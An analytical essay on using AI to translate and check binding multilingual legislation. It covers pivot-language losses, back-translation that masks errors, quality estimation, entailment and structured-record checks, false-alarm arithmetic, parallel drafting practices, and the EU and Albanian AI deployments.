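Going through English lowered accuracy by 13.0 percentage points in Spanish and 30.6 in Hindi, in addition to the loss from dividing the work. In Hindi, the English route turned 106 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only 14 wrong answers. One error began when the model translated the name of the American football player Kony Ealy as "Be Like Eli". The next agent took this to mean Eli Manning, a more famous player. The final answer named a real person, and nothing in it showed that a mistake had been made.

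Exact matching somewhat overstates the loss, since it counted "Sierra Highway" as wrong when the expected answer was "Sierra Freeway". Giving credit for shared words reduced the measured loss in Chinese from 27.7 points to 18.1, but made little difference in Hindi. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the loss grows with a language's distance from English, though they note that the model may also have had less training data for some languages.

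The experiment used one small model, compressed to run on a laptop, and none of the passages were legal texts. A larger current model with a glossary would probably lose much less. The figures are therefore better evidence that a written English step can damage a text than of how much it would damage a regulation.

A pivot can even help if a system handles the original language badly. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model that had the right evidence checked Romanian claims with 18% accuracy. Translating the claims into English first raised this to 51%, still far below the 80% it reached on English originals. The model only had to reach a verdict, not translate a text back into Romanian. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) reports slightly better translations from Piedmontese, a regional language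 of Italy, when they went through Italian, which is closely related.

### Agreeing with each other or with the source

The other experiment found that English made a model's behaviour more consistent across languages. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) gave models the same tasks in up to 41 languages and recorded which tools they chose, such as search, translation or calculation, and in what order. The tools did not run, so the experiment measured what the models tried to do, not what they achieved.

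A model may act differently even if it gets the same task twice in the same language. The researchers therefore divided the similarity between runs in different languages by the similarity between two runs in one language:

retention = similarity across languages / similarity within one language

For Llama 4 Maverick, the similarity was about 0.64 across languages and 0.90 within one, so it kept about 71% of its single-language consistency when the language changed. Four quite different large models all kept between 71% and 73% when they always chose the most probable next token. These percentages overstate the consistency because there were only five tools, so even unrelated tasks often led to similar sequences. Correcting for this chance similarity reduced retention to roughly a fifth of its former level.

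The models often began by translating the task into English. To test whether this mattered, the researchers removed the translation tool. The sequences became shorter, and agreement between languages seemed to rise only because short sequences look more alike. Among sequences of similar length, agreement fell in four of the six task sets for each of the three models that translated most, but in only one for Sarvam-M, which translated least. The evidence is weaker when all the tasks are combined, since only Gemma 3 then showed a clear drop.

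Requiring the models to translate first raised agreement for three of the four models, but not for Qwen3, which already began about 84% of its non-English tasks that way. When told to reason in the language of the task, Gemma 3 almost never did so in languages with non-Latin scripts.

Agrawal and colleagues found that going through English makes answers worse, while Mukherjee and colleagues found that it can make behaviour more consistent. Both findings can be true because the first experiment compared each answer with the correct one in the original language, and the second compared the languages with each other.

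If every translation of the airport rule goes through English and narrows the duty to safety, the translations will agree with each other but all lose half of the German rule. Direct translations might differ more, since some might keep both meanings and others choose one, but on average they could be closer to the German. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that consistency across languages was a poor guide to accuracy, and that in a quarter of their comparisons the more consistent results were less accurate.

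They did not use legal texts either, and a sequence of tool choices is very different from a statute. But anyone testing AI translation of laws could make the same mistake by measuring only how well the versions agree. If a law was drafted in English, versions close to the English are also close to the source, but if it was drafted in German, that closeness may mean that every translation has repeated the same error.

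## How can one check that two versions say the same thing?

A lawyer who reads English but not Estonian can check the Estonian version of a law by back-translation, which means having software translate it into English and comparing the result with the English version. This works if the software translates the Estonian text as it stands, including any mistakes, but some systems correct mistakes as they translate.

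### Back-translation

*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) tested back-translation on manuals for farm machinery, where a missing "must" or "not" can lead to injury. It planted 5,332 errors, one per passage, in the manufacturer's translations of two manuals, which covered 24 languages altogether. EuroLLM-1.7B, a much smaller relative of the European Parliament's model, then translated the passages back into English, once as released and once after further training on ten other manuals from the same manufacturer.

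One English sentence was "Used oil must be collected and disposed of." The altered Estonian version had "should" instead of "must", which turned a duty into advice. The trained model translated the Estonian back into English as "Used oil must be collected and sent to a disposal company." Anyone comparing the two English sentences would find "must" in both and approve the faulty Estonian text.

Before the extra training, 94% of the weakened obligations were still visible in the back-translation. Afterwards only 30% were, and in 62% of cases the model had restored the original duty. The model's score on COMET, the usual measure, rose from 80.0 to 84.9, so anyone choosing a back-translator by that score would have picked the one that hid more errors.

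The training rewarded the model for reproducing the English manual. In many training pairs the English had "must" where the other language used an imperative or an infinitive, so the model learned to write "must" whatever the translation contained. Its output hid more errors in passages that resembled its training data, but it also hid many in new passages.

EU legislation has the same features. It is full of set phrases, English uses "shall" where German may use the plain present tense, and each English sentence has up to 23 translations. A back-translator trained on Euramis might therefore learn to restore "shall" in the same way. Oksanen used a small model and no legislation, so the size of the effect could be very different. Still, a general system looks like the safer choice.

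Even a general system can make a mistake when translating back that cancels one it made in the first translation. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models that relies on round trips, acknowledges this old objection but cites studies in which round-trip scores agreed well with human ratings. As with COMET, such agreement is more useful for ranking systems than for judging a single sentence.

A text may also get a high round-trip score only because it is predictable. *IndicDBBench* (2026) found that formulaic questions came back closer to the original than ordinary prose did, though they were not translated any better. Text that the system had left in English came back perfectly. Moran and colleagues found such untranslated passages in the privacy policies they studied, and back-translation would not have caught any of them.

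A model can also compare the original with its back-translation. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), a model scores the back-translation from 0 to 100 for preserved meaning, places it in one of ten quality categories and lists the errors. But the model Oksanen used as a judge treated most pairs of "must" and "should" as equivalent, so it would have missed weakened duties even if the back-translation reproduced them accurately.

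Back-translation is still useful for readers who don't know the language. Oksanen cites a study in which it helped physicians catch a critical error in a high-risk medication instruction more often than automatic quality scores did. In another study, with 52 users, it made them more confident but did not improve their translations.

### Quality estimation and direct checking

Quality estimation checks a translation without translating it back into the source language. Software compares the translation with the source and gives it a score, and some systems also mark words as possible errors. Engineers train these systems on human ratings, as with COMET, or on correct translations to which errors have been added.

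These scores can help to decide what to review first. Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026), in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, audited EU20, a set of five English tests for language models that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. They used xCOMET, a metric related to COMET that can work without a human reference. The median score was 0.97–0.98 for short science questions but 0.42–0.65 for a test about continuing everyday stories. Longer texts tended to score lower in all five tests, so a long, correct article of legislation could score lower than a short, incorrect one.

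The audit's simplest check, a search for empty fields, needed no language skills. In the story test, 327 of the 10,042 items had at least one translation with missing answer options, and most of these gaps affected two or more languages. The equivalent check for a law is to count the articles, paragraphs and points in each version, which would catch a missing paragraph but not a missing phrase such as "without undue delay".

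In a study of how translation errors distort model tests, Thellmann and colleagues compared automatic error marking with marking by professional translators. The translators checked 225 passages from EU20 in nine languages for errors. GPT-5.2 found 44% of the errors they marked, xCOMET 32% and GPT-4o-mini 9%. Some of the misses were only disagreements about where an error began and ended, and because each language had one translator, the study could not measure how closely two translators would have agreed. Still, the best system missed too many errors to serve as the only check.

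When a question contained a translation error, models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly, and 6 to 11 points less likely if they had solved the English original. The ranking of the models barely changed, because the errors lowered their scores about equally. In a law, however, the accuracy of the other rules doesn't help a person who breaks a mistranslated one.

Oksanen also trained EuroLLM-1.7B to compare the English with the translation directly and report any difference. The table shows the share of planted errors that each method revealed.

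| Planted error | Back-translation, untrained | Back-translation, trained | Direct checker, untrained | Direct checker, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation | 94% | 30% | 20% | 96% |
| Removed negation | 85% | 66% | 28% | 98% |
| Opposite word | 70% | 60% | 17% | 93% |
| Changed number | 97% | 93% | 26% | 85% |
| Changed unit | 100% | 88% | 15% | 62% |

Training thus made the checker far better, because it learned to report differences, but made the back-translator worse, because it learned to produce the expected English. The checker had mostly learned to detect the kinds of change it was trained on, however. It caught most numbers that were ten times too large but missed many that were ten times too small, and it missed every change from "Nm", a unit of torque, to "N".

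A few lines of ordinary code that compared numbers and units caught all of those changes, but also flagged 38% of harmless edits, such as a different thousands separator. Separators can confuse people too. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Commission Decision (EU) 2021/1428* (2021) replaced "RON 2 326 million" with "RON 2,326 million" in the English text of a decision on aid at a Romanian airport. The amount is unchanged if the comma separates thousands, as is usual in English, but a thousand times smaller if it marks a decimal, as in Romanian.

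### Asking both versions the same questions

Another method is to ask the questions a reader would have, such as who must act and by when, and check whether the answers from both versions match. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) automates this for people who speak only English. A language model lists the facts in the English source, writes questions about them, and answers each question from the source and again from a back-translation. Software then measures how similar the answers are.

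When errors were planted in translations of Covid-19 information, the average similarity was 0.82 after a spelling mistake and 0.50 after a change of meaning. On real medical translations, the method led to better decisions about which translations to accept than established quality scores did.

The average can hide a serious error, though. Suppose a clause leads to four questions and three pairs of answers match exactly. The fourth pair is "less than three years" and "at least three years". Half the words match, so a measure of shared words gives that pair 0.5, and the clause averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875, although the condition is reversed. For a law, it would be better to show a reviewer every pair of answers that differ.

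Ki and colleagues chose back-translation because models answered questions better when everything was in English. They assumed that a good translation system was unlikely to mask errors. Oksanen's results show that whether a system masks errors depends on its training. Having the model answer directly from the Estonian text would avoid this masking, but a model that reads Estonian less well could then give different answers even where the two versions agree.

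Incomplete answers also cause false alarms. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025) used questions to find contradictions between texts in different languages on the same subject, mainly health. Some apparent contradictions arose because the model had left a detail out of one answer. If a model answering questions about a legal text mentioned an exception in one language but left it out in the other, two identical rules would look different.

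Questions with a single correct answer reduce this problem. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, studied 250 school maths problems that professionals had translated from English into ten languages. Strong models did worse in the other languages, but when most of them failed a translated question, the translation was often wrong. One German translation left out the "not" in "How many girls are not in the girl scout?" In another, an instruction to round prices to the nearest dollar had become an instruction to round them up.

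After the researchers corrected the questions and improved the answer-reading software, which had, for example, misread French number formats, the gap between GPT-5's English and French scores shrank from 17.6 percentage points to 1.2. Widespread failure by good models is therefore a useful sign of a bad translation, at least where someone already knows the right answer.

But a correct answer does not prove that the translation is right. One problem had "Thursday" where the English had "Tuesday", which made it strictly unsolvable, yet most models guessed the intended meaning and got the right answer. Peter and colleagues found the error only by reading the question themselves. A model could also guess the intended meaning of a mistranslated law, especially if it had seen the correct English version in training.

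### Does each version follow from the other?

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two versions of a rule mean the same if each entails the other:

*A* ⊨ *B* and *B* ⊨ *A*

Checking whether each version entails the other shows how they differ. "Report the accident immediately" entails "report the accident promptly", but a prompt report need not be immediate, so the first version is stricter. If neither entails the other, the versions cover different cases or contradict each other.

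The Romanian state aid clause contradicts the correct text, because it exempted firms at least three years old instead of younger ones. Take a small limited company that has lost more than half its capital, and let *a* be its age in years. Leaving aside the definition's other grounds, the two versions amount to:

Correct text: in difficulty if and only if *a* ≥ 3

Romanian text: in difficulty if and only if *a* < 3

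No age satisfies both conditions, so the two versions disagree about every such firm.

The logic is simple once someone has written it down, but a model that compares the original sentences must first work it out from almost identical wording. The age limit is part of an exception within a definition, and that definition determines who cannot receive aid. Models that give the same answer to a question and its negation could easily misinterpret these nested conditions.

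Entailment software is imperfect on easier material too. When Ki and colleagues used it to check facts that GPT-4o had extracted from English sentences, it rejected about one in seven as contradicting the source sentence. Some of those facts were presumably wrong, but the software probably also rejected some correct ones.

### Turning each rule into a record

A structured record splits a rule into its parts (who, what, when and with which exceptions) and stores each in its own field. A model fills in a record for each version, using only that version's text. Ordinary code then compares the records.

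| Field | Correct text | Original Romanian text |
|---|---|---|
| Type of firm | Limited company | Limited company |
| Condition | Lost more than half its capital | Lost more than half its capital |
| Excepted size | Small or medium-sized | Small or medium-sized |
| Excepted age: comparison | **Less than** | **At least** |
| Excepted age: number | 3 | 3 |
| Excepted age: unit | Years | Years |
| Result | In difficulty | In difficulty |

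The difference between the two sentences is small and hard to spot in a long definition, but here it appears in one field out of seven, so a reviewer can quickly see where the problem is. Comparing only the numbers would have missed it, because the number is 3 in both.

Models can extract legal content this way on a large scale. Nenadic and Calandrino (2025), in *Overcoming Language Barriers*, used a model to label privacy policies from more than 35,000 websites aimed at readers in Switzerland and the EU, without translating them first. Each label described a whole policy, for instance whether it mentioned a particular right. Recording every condition in a regulation is much harder, so their work shows that the approach is practical but not that it is accurate enough for regulations.

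Some words cannot be recorded as a single value. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021), on machine-readable law, describes Canadian legislation in which the English word "any" has two possible French counterparts, although both languages have equal authority. A field with room for only one value would force the model to choose, just as a translator into English has to choose a meaning for *Sicherheit*. The field should therefore hold both meanings, or the original word with a note that it is ambiguous.

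Records can also match when the versions differ in legal meaning. If two versions both contain "contract", the fields match even if national lawyers understand the word differently.

### Three firms, aged two, three and thirteen

Lawyers often test a rule by asking how it would apply to a particular person. One can compare two language versions in the same way, by applying each to the same invented facts. The firms below are all small limited companies that have lost more than half their capital. The last column adds an invented mistranslation, "three years or less", for comparison.

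| Age of firm | Correct text: "less than three years" | Romanian text: "at least three years" | Invented error: "three years or less" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Can get aid | No aid | Can get aid |
| Exactly 3 years | No aid | Can get aid | Can get aid |
| 13 years | No aid | Can get aid | No aid |

The Romanian text gives the opposite result for all three firms, so testing any one of them would have revealed the error. The 13-year-old firm is as old as one of the two companies in *On Air Media*. Anyone who had tested that example on two language versions in 2014 would have found the mistake years before a court did.

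The test needs the three-year-old firm because it is the only one whose result changes under the invented error, "three years or less". The faulty text would have passed a test that used only firms aged two and thirteen. For each limit in a rule, the cases should include one just below it, one exactly on it and one above it. Each yes-or-no condition needs a case where it is met and one where it is not. A rule with five such conditions has 2⁵ = 32 combinations, which software can check easily but a person would find tedious.

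Fact cases suit legal texts because they test who owes what. Two versions with very different wording can pass, but even a tiny difference fails if it changes someone's duties. Officials who read neither language can also understand a result such as "this firm gets aid in Bucharest but not in Dublin".

The method finds only differences that somebody thought to test. Vague terms can also produce false differences. If a firm reports an accident after two days, a model may classify that as "prompt" in one language but not in another, though the two words are equally vague. A model may also guess the intended rule instead of applying the written one, as most models did with "Thursday". It is safer to have the model fill in a record from each version and let ordinary code work out the results, because code applies the recorded rule without guessing what the legislators meant.

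### Comparing all 24 versions

With records and fact cases, many versions can be compared at once. Instead of comparing 276 pairs of texts, software can produce 24 records of the state aid clause and put them side by side. According to the account in Comparative Law and Language, the 2021 correction brought the Romanian text into line with the other versions. So before the correction, 23 records would have contained "less than" and the Romanian one "at least". Applying all 24 versions to the three firms would have given 72 answers, and the three Romanian ones would have stood out.

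Some evidence suggests that comparing translations with each other works about as well as back-translation. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested both on 3,000 English translations of passages in Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture. One method ranked the translations by risk, based on how unusual the source passage was and how far the translation differed from those of other models. Checking the riskiest 20% caught 147 major errors, or 71% of the total. Back-translation caught 139, including 128 of the same errors. About three in four of the passages on either list had no major error, even though the researchers had deliberately included many difficult ones.

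A version that differs from all the others is worth checking, but it may be the correct one, as the German text was in the fish case. The others may share an error from a pivot text. If the English draft itself was wrong, all 24 records may match, so someone still has to check whether the rule makes sense.

### Few tests on real laws

Researchers have published very little on detecting divergences between official versions of the same law. They have tested detection methods on farm manuals, medical texts, maths problems and scripture, often with planted errors. Planted errors are convenient because the researcher knows where they are, but they tend to be simpler than real ones. For example, a model planting an error replaces "must" with "should" and leaves the rest of the sentence alone, whereas a human translator may recast the whole sentence.

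The EU's published corrections contain many real errors that can be used to test detection software. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined a random sample of 100 corrected errors in EU acts and classified 46 as affecting the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a provision. Excluding scope, the most debatable category, leaves only 20. A test should therefore separate corrections that change obligations from those that fix spelling.

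The study also searched for the errors in a legal dataset used to train AI. In 95.5% of the 2,082 cases where it could tell the wrong wording from the right one, the dataset contained the wrong wording. A model trained on that data may have learned the error. Its training data may also have included the correct version in other languages, or the correction itself, so a good result on old corrigenda could partly reflect memorization. The fairest test would use errors that the institutions corrected after the model's training ended.

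### Can a model judge its own family's work?

Many of these checks use a language model as the judge. If a related model produced the translation, the judge may prefer it for its style. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites research whose title states that such evaluators "recognize and favor their own generations".

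For binding texts, a shared misreading is probably more dangerous than a preference for familiar style, because the preference raises a score while the misreading hides the error. For example, in a rule about the certificate for a machine "which must bear the owner's name", "which" could refer to the certificate or the machine. If a model assumes that it refers to the certificate, it will translate the phrase that way into French. A related model checking the French may well make the same assumption and find nothing wrong.

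Running the same model twice does not solve this. In the study of EU corrections, two readers agreed in 95.8% of cases on whether an error was serious, but both readers were the same model, so their agreement shows only that the model was consistent. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), another study of Pali, used a panel of judges that did not include any of the translating models. It also gave the judges three existing translations of each passage for comparison, which nobody has when checking a new law.

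There is no figure for how much accuracy is lost when a model checks legal translations produced by a model from the same family. Any error it reports is worth investigating, but a finding of "no difference" should count for much less. A model from another developer is preferable, though the check is still only partly independent because most large models have learned from the same public EU texts.

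The problem is worse in smaller languages. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini and Llama models in 15 languages, including Maltese. Accuracy tended to be higher in languages grammatically closer to English, though English did not always score highest. The models also leaned towards neutral or positive answers when a task required judgement, which makes them less reliable for checking. These were small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones should do considerably better.

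There is almost no direct evidence for Irish and Maltese. EU20 leaves out both languages, so neither of Thellmann and colleagues' studies covers them, and the Parliament's test suggests that COMET is unreliable for Maltese. A model judge's confidence doesn't show that it knows a language. Niklaus and colleagues' instructions told their Swiss judge that it had native-level command of every Swiss national language, including Romansh, but such an instruction doesn't give a model that command. The many known errors in the Irish GDPR would make a better test of whether a model can check Irish law.

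### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a law has 1,000 provisions and two of its versions diverge in 10 of them. A detector finds 90% of the divergences and wrongly flags 5% of the other provisions.

| | Versions diverge | Versions agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of about 59 alarms are real, or 15%. This may seem surprising for a detector that is right about 95% of the time. But there are 99 times as many sound provisions as faulty ones, so a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the real divergences do. If *p* is the share of provisions that diverge, *r* the share of divergences found and *f* the share of sound provisions wrongly flagged, then

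share of alarms that are real = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

For half of the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

Oksanen's checker did even worse on real text. It flagged 20 of 500 unaltered Finnish passages, and only one of the 20 contained a real difference, a missing "whenever possible". Ten false alarms came from *tulee*, a normal Finnish way of expressing an obligation, which the checker treated as "should". The other nine came from passages where the English used a negative and the Finnish expressed the same thing positively. The same checker had found more than 90% of the planted changes to obligations and negations, so success with planted errors is a poor guide to how many alarms on a real translation will be justified.

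It may also have missed real differences. Of 20 passages it had not flagged, one contained an added word and another did not match because of a mistake in preparing the data. The sample is very small, but it is a reason not to assume that unflagged passages match.

A second check can remove many false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones, about 8 real and 5 false alarms remain, which is much easier to review. However, the two checks together miss 2 of the 10 divergences instead of 1. These figures also hold only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A related model that misreads *tulee* in the same way would not remove the resulting false alarms.

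### What 276 pairs mean for reviewers

The number of alarms from the detector grows quickly with the number of languages. The figures below are for a single law and assume that each pair of versions has 10 divergences per 1,000 provisions and that a person needs ten minutes to look at each alarm.

| Comparison | Pairs | Real alarms | False alarms | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 | 9 | 50 | 10 hours |
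| Every version with English | 23 | 207 | about 1,140 | 225 hours |
| Every version with every other | 276 | about 2,480 | about 13,660 | 2,700 hours |

Comparing all the pairs would take one person more than a year and a half. It would also require reviewers for combinations such as Maltese and Estonian, and few lawyers can read both.

Many of those alarms would concern the same mistake. The Romanian error would appear in all 23 pairs that include Romanian, and the detector would probably flag about 21 of them. Grouping the alarms by provision and language would let one reviewer handle them together, with strong evidence that the Romanian text was the problem. But false alarms can form groups too. If the software misreads a normal Finnish phrase, it may flag Finnish against all 23 other languages, and a reviewer could mistake the number of alarms for proof that the Finnish text is wrong.

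Comparing each version only with English takes far fewer comparisons, but misses some differences between the other versions. For example, the French translation may require the owner's name on the certificate and the Italian one on the machine. Both are possible readings of the English "which", so both translations could pass, even though a manufacturer would have different duties in France and Italy. With records, a reviewer could find this without comparing all 276 pairs of versions, because the French and Italian entries in the same field would differ. The reviewer would then only need to ask the drafters what the English was supposed to mean.

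## How should people and AI divide the drafting and the checking?

Drafters can most easily explain what they meant while they are still writing. Once ministers have agreed on a sentence, even a small clarification can reopen the argument. An institution that wants binding versions in several languages must therefore decide when to bring in the other languages. It can translate a finished text, draft the versions side by side, or first write the rule in a structured form and generate every version from that.

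### Translating a finished text

The EU's process comes closest to this method, although its translators start before the text is final. Legislators negotiate one text, and everyone knows which version the others should match. AI fits in easily because it speeds up the existing translation step.

The weakness is that translators' questions come late. A translator may notice that "which must bear the owner's name" has two meanings only days before adoption, when the negotiators have moved on to another file. Faster translation would help if institutions used the saved time to translate earlier. On the day officials finish a draft, AI could produce rough French and German translations for almost no cost, only to expose ambiguities in the English. But if institutions use the saved time to shorten the schedule, translators will have even less chance to ask what a sentence means.

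### Parallel drafting in Canada and Switzerland

The English and French versions of Canada's federal laws have equal authority. Officials used to write the laws in English and then send them to translators. Since 1978 the Department of Justice has assigned two drafters to each bill, one for each language. Both take instructions from the same officials, and neither translates the other's work. They compare their texts as they go, so a problem in the French can lead to a change in the English. Specialists in legal language then check that the two versions match.

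The drafters also have to serve two legal systems, because Quebec has its own civil law while the other provinces use common law. They sometimes put two terms side by side in the same language, such as "real property" for common lawyers and "immovables" for civil lawyers.

Parallel drafting doesn't prevent every divergence. In 1988, ten years after the method began, Canada's parliament made it a crime to launder the proceeds of certain offences. The English text listed ways of handling the property and ended with "or otherwise deals with". The French list had no catch-all. Two men connected with a second-hand shop in Quebec were later charged for buying goods that an undercover officer had presented as stolen. In *R. v. Daoust* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada looked for the meaning both versions shared, which was the narrower French one. It didn't cover buying, so the charge failed.

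Switzerland gets some of the same benefit with less duplication. Federal officials write most first drafts in German and some in French, and translators produce the other versions. A committee of linguists and government lawyers then examines the German and French texts together while both can still change. The Italian version usually comes later, so it has less influence on the wording. Parliament's own drafting committee checks that all three versions correspond before the final vote. Full parallel drafting is more common in bilingual cantons such as Bern.

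Neither country's method would be easy to extend to 24 languages. Canada needs two drafters who can read each other's work, while the EU would need 24. AI could write the other versions, but somebody would still have to check them after every change. Suppose legislators make 300 changes to a bill and 100 of them remain in the final text. Keeping 23 other versions up to date throughout means checking 300 × 23 = 6,900 passages. At two minutes each, that takes 230 hours. Waiting until the text is final reduces this to 2,300 passages, or about 77 hours.

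One AI system writing 24 versions is also a poor substitute for 24 drafters, because it does not reveal when the instructions are unclear. The Canadian method works because two lawyers hear the same instructions, and any difference in how they understand them shows that the instructions were unclear.

A cheaper but untested compromise would be to have people draft in two or three quite different languages and use AI to list the choices a translator would have to make in the remaining ones. For a French version, the drafters might have to decide what "which" refers to. If the text was first drafted in German, they might have to decide whether *Sicherheit* means safety, security or both. The AI system would then apply their decisions.

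### Writing the rule before the words

The third method starts with a structured record of the kind that can help compare existing versions. Drafters would first agree on who must do what, under which conditions and by when. Software would then write all 24 texts from that record. To raise a limit from 10 litres to 20, the legislators would change one field, and the software would update every version.

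Researchers have turned laws into code since at least the 1980s, when a team at Imperial College London wrote a large part of the British Nationality Act as a logic program. More recently, researchers in France designed Catala, a programming language that lets lawyers and programmers work through a statute together and put the code next to the sentence it implements. The researchers used Catala to write the rules on French family benefits and found a mistake in the official software.

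These projects began with finished laws, but in 2018 a New Zealand government team used existing schemes to test a method closer to drafting. Policy officials, legislative drafters and programmers mapped the concepts and decisions in a rule before writing the text and the code. None of this work produced binding versions in several languages, but it shows that people can write some rules precisely enough for a computer to apply them. Rules on benefits and taxes suit the method well because they consist largely of amounts, dates and conditions.

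The main danger of generating legal text from a program is that the program needs an answer even where the legislators gave none. Suppose a warehouse operator must report "a chemical leak of 10 litres or more". This wording leaves open whether the operator must report two six-litre leaks on the same afternoon. A court could decide that later, but a programmer has to decide in advance whether to add the two amounts together. If the programmer decides not to, the software may write "in a single leak" in all 24 languages, although the legislators never discussed the point.

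Different people also fill such gaps differently. When Alice Witt and colleagues in Australia had several coders turn the same copyright provisions into code, their interpretations varied. Such variation is useful during drafting because drafters can ask the legislators to settle each disagreement, but it is harmful if only one person or model fills in the record and nobody sees the choices.

A record can mark a field as deliberately open and store the word "promptly" instead of a number of hours. But each language then needs an equally vague word, so the translation problem returns. It also returns if the record's labels are English words such as "contract", because the record then works as an English pivot even though it looks like neutral data.

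Legislators would also have to decide the record's legal status. If they voted only on the 24 language versions, the record would be a working document that courts could ignore. If they also adopted the record as law, it would become a 25th version that could differ from the others. They could settle such conflicts by making the record prevail, but then few citizens or members of parliament could read the text that bound them.

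The method therefore seems most useful for parts of a law. Drafters could keep a record of thresholds, deadlines, definitions and exceptions, and write the rest in ordinary language. The European Commission already drafts legislation in LEOS, an editor that stores each article and paragraph in a standard computer format. This format identifies the parts of the document but not the duties in them, so somebody would still have to identify the duties.

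### When one text should prevail

Companies that sign a contract in two languages often agree that one version prevails. This makes sense if both sides have lawyers who can read that version. The companies negotiate only that text, and can use an AI translation to help their staff follow it. An error in the translation may still cause confusion, but it doesn't change what the parties owe each other.

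If the parties have chosen equally authoritative versions, a tribunal applying the UNIDROIT Principles, a widely used set of model rules for international contracts, starts with a preference for the version in which the parties originally wrote the contract. This works less well if they drafted both versions together.

Letting one language version of a text prevail over the others mainly disadvantages people who had no real choice about the language. For example, a Polish builder might sign a contract in Dutch and Polish which says that the Dutch text prevails. If the Polish version promises overtime pay and the Dutch one doesn't, the builder has agreed to terms that only the employer could read. AI makes such translations cheap, so employers may offer more of them, and workers may trust them.

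French employment law has a fairer rule. A foreign employee can ask for a translation of a written employment contract, and both texts are then authoritative in court. If they differ, the employer can use only the text in the employee's language against the employee. This gives the employer, who arranges the translation, a reason to check it.

Legislation resembles the builder's contract more than a deal between two companies, because citizens can't negotiate the language of a law or refuse to sign it. A prevailing text is easier to justify when the alternative is no translation. A city that uses AI to explain its parking rules in Somali or Ukrainian helps its residents, as long as it tells them which text is binding and doesn't punish them for following an error in the translation.

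### What the EU institutions use now

People in the European Parliament already use AI to draft EU laws. According to *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, about 2,100 people there, roughly a fifth of the staff, used AI every day in July 2026. Several committee chairs complained that members and their assistants were using it to write amendments. They pointed to a surge in amendments that needed translation, recognisable drafting styles and references to laws that didn't exist.

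AI can therefore add to the translators' work as well as reduce it. AI can generate an amendment in seconds, but a single new sentence may need 23 translations. A reference to a law that doesn't exist also wastes time in every language, because translators discover the error only when they look for the law's official wording.

The Parliament's response is EPGenAI Hub, a platform that gives members and staff access to models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral. In July the Parliament was testing it and hoped to start the rollout as early as September. In November, *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) still described the Parliament as building it. The platform runs on the Parliament's own systems, which should reduce the risk of confidential drafts leaking. No reported results show whether it improves the amendments.

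The European Commission offers AI tools such as eBriefing, eReply and eSummary alongside eTranslation. They help public administrations, civil society and small businesses to translate, write and improve texts. Briefings and replies are very different from binding articles, so these tools aren't evidence that AI writes the Commission's legislative proposals. The clearest established use of AI in legal work is translation. Clément-Wilz and colleagues describe how lawyer-linguists at the Court of Justice have received suggestions from eTranslation and the commercial system DeepL Pro since 2019. The suggestions appear in the same program as the translators' other resources, and the translators decide what to use.

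### Albania's plans and results

Countries that want to join the EU must translate the *acquis*, the whole body of EU law, into their own languages and bring their laws into line with it. In December 2023 Albania announced that it would use ChatGPT for this. Semafor's *ChatGPT could help a country get into the EU* (2023) reported a plan to translate thousands of pages and identify the changes that Albanian law needed. Prime Minister Edi Rama promised that the technology would replace "an army of translators and a battalion of lawyers" and said that the government would present a successful test at an EU summit that month.

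Reports of what happened next are less clear. Res Publica's *Albania* found no further public announcement about the ChatGPT idea apart from a €2.6 million tender for using AI to bring EU rules into Albanian law. By July 2025 the government had used ChatGPT to find where Albanian legislation differed from EU law, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania eyes AI-run ministry as PM Rama pushes digital governance* (2025). The Albanian government's *Albania Making Rapid Progress in Modernizing Public Administration Through Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the transfer of more than a quarter of a million pages at "a breathtaking speed". Scan TV's *EU integration is being accelerated by artificial intelligence* gives a figure of over 100,000 pages and mentions automatic translation and tables that match Albanian provisions to EU ones.

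These accounts indicate that Albania is using AI on a large scale, but none gives an error rate, so they don't show how accurate the translations are. Their page counts also differ, perhaps because they define the *acquis* differently. Of the promised benefits, speed is the easiest to achieve with software. Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026) argues that Albania's AI projects risk treating symptoms while deeper reforms lag behind.

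Albanian isn't yet an official EU language, so a mistake in these translations doesn't make authentic texts diverge. But officials who work from a faulty translation may write the mistake into national law. If Albania joins, lawyer-linguists in the EU institutions will revise the translations to produce the official Albanian versions. AI could help Albania avoid the rush and mass corrections of the 2004 enlargement by producing drafts years in advance, if people use those years to check them.

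IPN's *The EU introduces artificial intelligence in the analysis of the legislation* reports that the Commission has also begun to use AI tools in the negotiations, to analyse candidate countries' laws, because of the growing workload. If the Commission and Albania use related models, both could misread a provision in the same way. The Commission could guard against this by having Albanian lawyers apply a sample of provisions to invented cases without AI.

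### Who answers for an error?

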